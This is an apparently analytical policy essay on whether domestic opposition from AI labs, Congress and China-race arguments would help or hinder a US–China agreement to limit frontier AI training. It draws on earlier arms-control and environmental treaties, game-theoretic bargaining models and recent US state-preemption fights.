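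Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, but Helms held no hearings on it for two years. When the laboratory directors testified in October 1999, they would not guarantee that the new program could fully replace testing. They did not campaign against the treaty, but their doubts gave senators a respectable reason to vote no. On October 13 the Senate voted 48 for and 51 against, and the treaty needed 67 votes to pass.

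The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would probably have failed in the US Senate in 1999 even with firmer support from the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Only four Republicans voted for it, and most Republican senators had voted to convict President Clinton at his impeachment trial earlier that year. The Republican leadership held the vote less than two weeks after scheduling it, although 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a postponement. Many opponents also doubted that monitors could detect very small tests.

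Rejecting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had few immediate consequences for the United States. The treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it, so the other members could not bring it into force on their own and penalize Washington for staying out. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and could continue its moratorium without giving up the option to resume.

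### What separated support from opposition

| | Chemical treaty | Bioweapons protocol | Montreal Protocol | Test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what the industry gave up | None needed, since companies did not sell poison gas | None for a stolen strain | New gases, expected within years | Simulations, still unproven |
| Risk to trade secrets | Low, after negotiated limits on access | High in routine visits | Low, since the rules limited output | Low, since most secrets belonged to the government |
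| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None that drug makers emphasized | Ban on CFC trade with members | None |
| Payment to those who lose | None to companies | None | Fund for developing countries | Research program for the laboratories |

PhRMA's positions on two treaties offer the clearest comparison. The association supported inspections of chemicals but resisted routine visits to biological plants. Its general attitude to treaties can't explain that difference, but trade secrets probably can. A chemical plant could often hide a process behind a screen or turn it off for an hour, while a drug company might lose its most valuable asset through a sample too small to see.

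Penalties on non-members also fit the pattern. Non-members risked losing trade under both treaties that the Senate approved, but American firms did not face the same kind of threat under the two that failed. Governments write such penalties only into agreements they already want, however, so the penalties may be partly a sign of support and not only a cause of it.

The industry could change its position before substitutes were available. DuPont needed only to believe that regulation would create a market for products it could develop. The laboratories also had a substitute, but proving that it worked required the tests the treaty banned.

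Payments explain the least about whether these agreements were ratified. The test ban offered the industry the most money, yet it was the only one of the four that the Senate voted down. The money secured the laboratories' cooperation, but their directors were still not confident enough to persuade skeptical senators. As Putnam's account of side payments would predict, money helps most when it goes to the people whose votes are in doubt.

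Involving companies early also seems to help. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, the chief American negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, as saying he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labor and Congress as with foreign governments. Chemical makers had years to adapt the inspection rules to their plants. But drug makers also had years to comment, so consultation can't make up for a conflict over what inspectors need to see.

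### What the draft agreement of November 2025 would require

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows what such a conflict could look like in AI. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, through a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, but the text is detailed enough to compare its requirements with those that earlier industries accepted or fought.

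| What labs would have to do | Closest precedent | How the industry responded |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Limits on CFC production | DuPont accepted them once it expected substitutes |
| Show inspectors all code and data for runs above 10²² operations | Routine visits to biological plants | Drug makers fought them |
| Declare all large groups of AI chips and keep them in monitored sites | Declarations of chemical plants | Chemical makers accepted them, with high thresholds |
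| Open suspected sites within 24 hours | Investigations of suspected violations | Both industries accepted them, with limits on access |
| End research on more powerful general AI and more efficient AI chips | The ban on nuclear tests | The laboratories went along but would not guarantee the substitute |
| Stop selling AI chips to non-members | Trade limits in the chemical and ozone treaties | These limits gave exporters a reason to support membership |

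The training cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Labs could still run these models and sell access to them, but could not improve them with large amounts of further training. Exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other specific uses would let labs develop some new products.

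The rules for chips would also reach well beyond the frontier labs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The chemical treaty's high thresholds, by comparison, kept inspectors out of most businesses.

Labs would probably find inspection of their training runs the hardest demand to accept. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing before it began. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model far smaller than the ones it already sells. None of the four earlier treaties gave a rival government this kind of power over a private firm's daily work.

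The draft offers some protection for secrets. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and the coalition's technical body would have to guard against copying. But that body could also request a copy of the trained model, and another article requires it to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. A lab's lawyers would surely ask how it could guard against copying while sharing everything it receives. Unless negotiators resolved this conflict, American labs would have stronger grounds for objecting than the drug makers did.

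Countries that stayed out would face severe penalties, since they could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Leaving would be even harder, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A new president could not easily reverse an American promise, which would make it more credible to Beijing but also make senators more reluctant to approve it.

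The draft has no compensation fund for labs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips if it paid for them. They also point to a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Similar payments might reduce opposition among AI researchers but would do little for shareholders who invested because they expected more powerful models.

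In the United States, the agreement would almost certainly need new legislation, whichever route the president chose. A ban on research might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Senators might also object that Washington and Beijing could amend the text between themselves, and that the head of the technical body could change some limits for 30 days without asking either government first.

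Scher and colleagues also describe a path with a smaller first step, in which the United States and China would exchange information about their data centers and most dangerous systems, but not model weights or algorithms, and give notice of major training runs. These measures resemble the declarations that chemical and drug makers accepted. They would be a more realistic test of the labs' willingness to cooperate than the full agreement.

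### Where the analogies fail

The most important difference is what each industry stood to lose. Chemical makers did not sell poison gas, and DuPont earned nearly all its money from other products. The draft AI agreement would end the work that frontier labs exist to do. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, which makes them a little more like DuPont. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business outside AI. Yet these two have been the most willing to endorse a slowdown, so the comparison with DuPont may predict their views poorly. But Anthropic's Amodei has rejected a pause, so even a lab that supports a slowdown might oppose a halt.

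Trade secrets are also harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones. A chemical inspector can check for a banned substance without learning how a plant makes its permitted ones. An AI inspector has to examine a lab's training methods to confirm that it uses only approved ones, and a skilled inspector can remember a useful idea without copying a file. Better technology for monitoring chips could reduce this problem, but Scher and colleagues expect that robust versions might take years to develop.

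The chemical and ozone treaties also dealt with substances whose properties stay the same, but AI training methods keep improving. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a lab could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research on better methods and letting officials lower the limits. Labs would therefore have to accept a restriction that could tighten after ratification, whereas chemical makers knew roughly what they were agreeing to.

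The weapons laboratories may be a guide to how expert testimony would influence a Senate vote on an AI treaty. Few senators could judge for themselves whether simulations could replace nuclear tests, and few today could judge whether inspectors would detect a secret training run in China. If the heads of the leading AI labs testified that they could not be sure of detection, that might be enough for 34 senators to vote against a treaty, which would block it. The comparison is a poor guide to how private labs would respond to money, because the government was already paying for nearly all of the weapons laboratories' work.

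## Whether limits at home help or hurt a negotiator

Opposition at home can block an agreement, but a negotiator can also cite it to demand better terms. To judge its effect, we first need to know what two governments would do without domestic politics.

### Two states without domestic politics

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when self-interest would lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning makes no difference) to 1 (the winner takes all). If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. The researchers assume that a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure they draw from expert surveys, and that a winner that paused never loses control.

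In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so a pause is more like a slower, perfectly safe race than a permanent halt. The state's chances depend on its lead, what its rival does, and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is 0.1, two equal states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they act alike, but if one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses has an 18 percent chance.

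Let P be a state's chance of winning if both act alike, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing. If its rival pauses, the state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, the state does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equal states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

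| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, if C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforced agreement could solve it. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If C is above 8.9, both pause without any agreement.

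A large lead can make the follower race where two equal states with the same C could both have paused. Suppose C is 3 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both acted alike. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. This complicates Anthropic's argument that a long American lead would make safety easier, since a cautious leader may still face a reckless follower.

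The researchers argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite open letters from AI scientists, new government safety institutes and polls, including one where 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a government may not act on its voters' estimate. If it listens mainly to firms that would profit from winning, it may act as if W were higher. With σ at 0.1 and C at 1, two equal states could both pause when W is 0.7 but would race when W is 1.

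The model also allows states only to race or pause, so they cannot bargain over terms. In real talks, governments would have to settle how strict the limits are and who makes the concessions, and domestic opposition might be useful to a negotiator in that bargaining.

### Schelling's claim and the risk of deadlock

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions often gets better terms. If the law fixes what an American president may offer, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the other side must accept those terms or go without a deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

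Putnam agrees that a small win-set can be an advantage, but warns that if it shrinks too far, the two countries' win-sets no longer overlap and the talks deadlock. The earlier strictness example illustrates both effects. The home government can sign limits up to 6, 4 or 2, depending on how much weight it gives to firms. Suppose the foreign government accepts nothing below 3, and the two governments split the difference between 3 and the home limit.

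| Home limit | Agreement | Public's gain | Firms' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 22.75 | 14 |
| 2 | None | 0 | 0 |

A home limit of 4 produces softer terms than a limit of 6, as Schelling would predict, while a limit of 2 produces no deal. The softer terms help only firms, which lose 4 less, while the public gains 2 less. A government that weighs the two equally would count this as an improvement of 2, but one that cares only about the public would prefer the limit of 6, even though it weakens the government's bargaining position.

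A government whose real limit is 6 might therefore claim that it is 4. But it may not know the foreign minimum. If that minimum were 5 instead of 3, an honest government would settle at 5.5 and gain 2.75 overall, while one that had claimed a limit of 4 and could not take it back would gain nothing. For a government that weighs firms and the public equally, the bluff is worthwhile only if the chance that the minimum is 5 is below about 42 percent.

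### What formal models found

Whether Schelling's claim holds depends partly on who knows what the limit is. In Iida's 1993 model, two negotiators divide a fixed prize, each player cares only about their own share, and a domestic ratifier can only accept or reject the result. If the negotiators know what will pass at home, domestic limits may or may not give them more bargaining power, even if the two countries are uncertain about each other. If the negotiators don't know what will pass, ratification can fail, but a negotiator with limits may still do better on average than one without them.

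*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff 1997) models an executive who needs a legislature to ratify a trade agreement. Without elections, a hawkish legislature helps the executive extract concessions only if it is not too hawkish. An election makes it harder for the executive to predict what the legislature will want. Under that uncertainty, as the two branches' preferences move further apart, ratification fails more often, the expected agreement becomes more protectionist and the executive loses influence over the foreign government, which is the opposite of what Schelling's claim predicts.

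Elections may matter even when no legislature votes on the deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) observes that formal ratification is rare and instead models a leader who must satisfy voters to stay in office. This model probably better fits a president who makes a political commitment on AI without asking the Senate for consent.

Both negotiators may have limits at home. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) finds that if one negotiator has a high constraint and the other only a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. With incomplete information, this result can reverse, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained.

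When the limits are similar, they may offset each other. If the home limit in the strictness example falls from 6 to 5 while the foreign minimum rises from 3 to 4, the governments still settle at 4.5, but with much less room for error. In Iida's 1996 model, limits on both sides likewise lead to relatively equal outcomes.

Negotiators can also create limits by making promises to their voters before talks begin. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* finds that such promises give a negotiator leverage if breaking them would be politically damaging. But if the damage would be similar on both sides, the negotiators face a prisoner's dilemma in which both make high demands that cannot all be met. If an American president promised never to accept Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese leader promised never to accept limits on AI without them, each promise might strengthen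 the negotiator who made it, but together they might make a deal impossible.

Most of these models assume that domestic ratifiers don't think ahead. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, lets a ratifier reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and everyone prefers any deal to none. Humphreys finds that the ratifier affects the outcome even though every deal is in the win-set, contrary to Putnam's reasoning. The ratifier usually helps the negotiator whose offers it prefers, and a more patient ratifier has more influence. The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and there is little room for compromise. In one example, the ratifier lowers the negotiators' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

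The effect also depends on what the ratifier wants. In an example with two issues, a ratifier with extreme views on the issue that divides the negotiators strengthens the home negotiator. But if the ratifier disagrees with both negotiators about the other issue, the foreign side can satisfy the ratifier on that issue without giving the home negotiator much. Suppose Washington and Beijing disagree about how strict AI limits should be, while American labs also want to sell in China, which neither government cares much about. Beijing could then win the labs' support by opening its market and concede nothing on strictness.

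Evidence from actual negotiations is thinner. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. This supports Schelling, although these successes may overstate the benefit if the same institutions also caused other talks to fail. König and Slapin (2004) cite evidence that parliaments can influence the European treaties governments negotiate, and use bargaining models to examine when this happened in the Treaty of Amsterdam talks. But such influence doesn't necessarily help the negotiator, since a parliament can also push for something the negotiator did not want.

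### Labs as an excuse

American negotiators could tell Beijing that they would like to accept a strict limit but their labs would never cooperate. The claim would be plausible, because a government usually knows its own domestic politics better than its rival does. Putnam expects negotiators to understate their win-sets for this reason. Ideally, they would convince the other side that the proposed deal will pass at home but one slightly more generous to that side will not.

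Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length. This convinced Schmidt that ending oil price controls immediately was impossible but ending them by 1981 was feasible. An American president could similarly ask the heads of the AI labs to explain to Chinese officials that the labs would accept limits on large training runs but not foreign inspection of their code.

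Beijing would have reasons to doubt American negotiators who said that resistance from AI labs limited what they could agree to. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported pacing, and Washington has already made Anthropic suspend two models. Chinese officials could reply that the labs are more willing, and the government more powerful, than the negotiators admit.

They might also see the labs as part of the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Those researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power. A negotiator who blames the companies will find it hard to persuade someone who doesn't think they are independent.

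A negotiator who exaggerates opposition at home can also make it real. Putnam notes that rallying supporters at home can effectively demonstrate commitment but may permanently change their attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. If the White House encouraged labs to denounce an inspection plan in order to impress Beijing, senators might quote those objections when the White House later asked them to approve a milder version.

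Democratic and authoritarian leaders both face limits at home. Germany's finance minister said in 1986 that cooperation has limits because democratic governments need electoral majorities, and Putnam defines ratification broadly enough to include undemocratic vetoes. But he adds that an entrenched dictatorship is less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. A Yugoslav negotiator, for example, said of the dispute over Trieste that his government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to. Any resistance that China's leaders face at home may therefore give them little leverage abroad. Elections do not necessarily prevent cooperation, either. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff argue in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* that states become more likely to cooperate on trade as they become more democratic.

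### Why a rival may doubt that a government can deliver

Opposition at home can help a negotiator ask for more, but it can also make the other side doubt that the negotiator can carry out the deal. Between 1985 and 1987, the Germans feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to keep any promise to cut the American budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Putnam considers this fear a key obstacle to economic coordination in those years.

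Doubt of this kind makes an agreement less valuable to the other side. Suppose American compliance with an AI agreement is worth 10 to Beijing, and Beijing loses 6 by complying itself. If Beijing is certain that the United States will comply, it expects to gain 4. If it thinks the chance is 80 percent and must comply first, it expects to gain only 2, and at 60 percent it expects to gain nothing. At 80 percent, it would need a guaranteed side payment of 2 to be as well off as under certainty. Beijing might also pretend to have doubts to get such a payment, a tactic Putnam describes.

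American negotiators would therefore want Beijing to believe that Congress and the labs will accept the agreed limits but nothing stricter. A law passed before signing could help persuade Beijing about both Congress and the labs, because it would show what Congress accepts and give the president power over a lab that refuses to comply. But it would also reveal the government's real limit, so the president could no longer exaggerate it.

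### Signals that could make a promise credible

Patell and Guest study the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal, meaning an action that requires enough sacrifice to reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. Their categories also apply to a promise to limit AI development, as in the examples below.

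| Signal | When the government pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge by the president | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Money spent on inspection equipment | A government planning to cheat would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The running costs of a monitoring center | A government planning to cheat would pay it too |
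| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it can recover the cost by complying | AI chips that a third country holds in escrow | The loss may be too small to deter cheating |

Escrow is the most interesting of these for AI. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and continue to use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Suppose breaking an agreement would benefit the United States by 8 and harm its reputation by 3. Chips worth more than 5 would be enough to deter it. But if advances in AI raised the benefit to 80, the same chips would do little to deter it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the government that made the promise was sincere but a later one has different aims.

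Neither problem covers involuntary defection. If the government owned the chips in escrow, it would lose them when a lab refused to comply, even if the government had done everything it could. If the labs owned the chips, each would have its own reason to cooperate. But they would probably resist sending their most valuable equipment abroad, so this arrangement could make the promise more credible but harder to ratify. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

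Giving Congress more control can help or hurt a negotiator, depending on the promise. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, because breaking a promise of restraint would then do more political damage. This works because each additional person who can object makes a strike less likely. But a promise to restrain private labs requires the government to act, so additional vetoes make it less credible. China might therefore welcome a stronger Congress in an agreement on first strikes but worry about it in an agreement on private labs.

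Technology could reduce the need for the labs' continuing consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding to AI chips a processor that can produce verifiable claims about how the chips have been and will be used. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison. Like other technology for monitoring chips, this would probably not be ready for an agreement in the near future.

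### Exit terms

A government may also find an agreement easier to sign if it can later leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a hypothetical agreement in which NATO members and China cap the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

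None of the earlier agreements the study reviews, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead set out how a single country can leave. The 1991 strategic arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, for example, allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Such clauses can cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but the United States and others do not recognize its withdrawal.

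An exit clause can widen the win-set at home. In the strictness example, a government that gives firms double weight cannot sign anything above 2 if firms expect to lose 4x. If the chance of an early exit lowered their expected loss to 3x, the limit would rise to 4, and a foreign minimum of 3 would no longer prevent a deal. But the foreign government would see that the agreement might not last, and if it raised its minimum above 4 in response, the deal would fail again.

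Exit terms also give firms something to lobby for. Companies with a stake in frontier AI could work to meet the formal conditions for relaxing the cap without reducing the danger. If the agreement instead has a fixed expiry date, labs that expect it to end could spend its last months preparing to expand, and they would know when to press their governments not to renew it.

A five-year term would always include at least one American presidential election. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government might lose office and its successor can renegotiate the agreement. The prospect of a new government can help the talks succeed or cause them to fail. In AI talks, Beijing might sign early so that a more hostile president would have to start from the existing terms, or wait because it expects a friendlier president.

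The proposed notice period seems short for an agreement that depends mainly on two countries. It is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a large data center and the signatories need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. But if the United States withdrew because its labs had persuaded a new president to let them race, China would have the same four months to respond. In that time, American labs could already be hiring staff, buying chips and preparing their next training runs.

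## Using foreign rivalry to resist regulation at home

Firms and officials can cite a foreign rival as a reason for less regulation at home, just as a negotiator can cite domestic opposition as a reason to concede less abroad. In American debates on AI, the rival is nearly always China.

### How the argument works

When a company or an official claims that a proposed rule would let China win the AI race, legislators who had been comparing the rule's benefits with firms' losses must also consider a possible loss of national security. Some undecided legislators then turn against the rule. Without the rule, the government has less to offer in talks with Beijing and less power to make its labs honor an agreement. Beijing then offers little in return, and the people who made the original claim can cite its caution as proof that they were right.

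The earlier strictness example shows how such a belief can sustain itself. A government that gives firms a weight of 1.5 could sign any agreement up to 4, and China wanted at least 3. Suppose American officials also think their country loses 2 for each unit of strictness if China cheats and nothing if it complies. If they are certain that China will comply, they would still accept up to 4, but if they are certain that it will cheat, they would accept only up to 2. A deal at 3 is possible only if they put the chance of compliance at 50 percent or higher. At 25 percent they would offer no more than 2.5, and China would refuse. They might then conclude that China never wanted limits, although it would have signed at 3 and nobody would have found out whether it would comply.

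Foreign rivalry is a stronger argument against a domestic rule than against an international agreement. A California law does little to slow a lab in Hangzhou, while a verified agreement would restrain both countries. A legislator who worries about China could therefore oppose the law and support the agreement. Some voters seem to think this way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The groups were too small to show how common this view is.

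### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the most detailed critique of the argument, Gilad Abiri (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction from near-term oversight. A government that believes this will postpone safety rules until its lead is secure. Abiri doesn't dispute that states are competing over AI, but asks whether deregulation would make the winner safer.

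The sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from 2024. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling computing costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. The ranking doesn't include models that labs keep internal, so the real gap may have been larger.

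The evidence about delay is weaker. British financial firms that joined a regulator's supervised testing program got authorization 40 percent faster. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. These cases suggest that a well-organized regulator works faster than a badly organized one, but they don't compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. The evidence is also of little use to supporters of a speed limit, because a speed limit is supposed to slow labs down.

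Abiri expects unregulated AI to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then to make biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls. A country could lead the AI race and still suffer all of these harms. If rivals copy or steal its models within months, they get the dangerous capabilities too. Even someone who cares only about beating China therefore has a reason to want rules on security and testing.

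The "mutual" in the title refers to a similar process in Beijing. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Abroad, American officials reject strict international caps because they expect authoritarian competitors to ignore them, while China warns against any framework that might contain its progress. But Beijing deregulated less than the comparison suggests. It kept security assessments and political controls, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while awaiting approval. Abiri concedes that the evidence on China's motives is circumstantial because Chinese officials do not deliberate in public.

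### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

OpenAI (2025) used the China argument against state laws in a submission to the White House, which had asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company listed among China's strategic advantages the country's "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", meaning that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wrote that the resulting burden could "undermine our national security" and that the American lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing".

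OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills OpenAI counted in state legislatures that year, including protection from state rules on frontier model security. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, according to Abiri.

The point about enforcement is partly persuasive, because a state attorney general can do little to a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. But OpenAI didn't estimate how much time or money the state bills would require, and many of the 781 were unlikely to become law. OpenAI also concluded from the narrow lead that the United States can't risk delay, whereas Abiri concluded from it that speed can't produce a lasting advantage. Which of them is right depends on what a country could do with a lead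 of a few months. If AI soon speeds up its own development, those months could matter a great deal, but the danger of losing control would also be greatest then.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws. Congress has so far been reluctant to do it.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without the moratorium, but Congress did not enact it. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who was working toward the same goal, had said when announcing an AI hearing earlier that year that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reports that Cruz faced opposition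 from important Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn. Lawmakers left the measure out of the defense bill, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025).

President Trump then acted alone, declaring in an executive order on December 11, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order*, 2025). The order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept conflicting rules, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lawsuits and funding conditions can discourage states from regulating AI, but they are much weaker than a federal statute.

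In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state regulation. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the subtitle of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

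Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws but also require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

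The China argument was therefore enough to move a president who already agreed with it, but it did not get a bare moratorium through Congress. It was also only one of several arguments. In his November post endorsing federal preemption, Trump emphasized economic growth and complained that states wanted to build "Woke AI".

Opponents of a moratorium can also invoke competition with China. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China will win if nobody wants to use American technology, and that Congress should pass federal standards before it considers overriding state laws.

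For a future agreement with Beijing, the content of the federal law matters more than whether it overrides state laws. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them would remove rules that labs have to follow and give the president no new power over the labs. The Senate version would add the power to block a release. Like Amodei's proposed agency, that power could help a president keep a promise to Beijing.

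### David Sacks and the model restrictions

When the White House restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar, objected on X. A year earlier, he wrote, Trump had said that the way to win the global AI race was to be "pro-innovation", and "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the post and reports that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems already level with the best American models on cybersecurity. This supports his case, since a delay could hold back American labs while their rivals kept going.

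Sacks had made a similar argument in January 2025, when he wrote that President Biden's executive order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". He added that China obviously would not. But by then China had required security assessments of public generative AI services for more than a year, though its rules differed from Biden's and political censorship was a large part of their purpose.

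The objection in June had no clear effect. OpenAI released its delayed model, GPT-5.6, widely a few weeks later, but it had negotiated with the government first, and the release could have resulted from those negotiations alone. The government did not give up reviewing models. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, officials and companies kept working on the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order required. Sam Altman called the process "very productive". Investors who complained at the time mostly objected that the rules were unpredictable, which was not Sacks's objection.

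### The best case for the argument

The China argument can be right even when people use it for selfish reasons. If the two countries are nearly level, even a short delay could change who leads. In the two-state model discussed earlier, a state that pauses while an equal rival races wins 18 percent of the time instead of 50. According to Abiri, Amodei told senators in 2023 that an American pause would "hand over its power" to adversaries. He now wants the industry to slow down, which is compatible with his earlier position if the slowdown is coordinated.

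Strict rules might also push development abroad. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies choose where to train models partly by how easy it is to comply with the law. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. But these founders were reporting intentions, and Tech Nation also emphasized shortages of capital and talent. How much moving would help a firm depends on the rule. A company can escape a limit on training by moving its data centers, unless export controls stop it from taking the chips, but it has to follow rules about what it may sell to Americans wherever it is based, unless it gives up the American market.

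The remaining argument is that a country that regulates itself first may lose bargaining power by giving away something it could have traded. In the earlier example of Beijing's incentives, Beijing gained 10 from American compliance and lost 6 from its own, so a deal left it 4 better off. If an American law already provided 5 of those 10, an agreement would add only 5, which is less than the 6 Beijing would lose by complying, so Beijing would do better not to sign. A race advocate could reasonably conclude that the United States should not slow down until China offers something in return.

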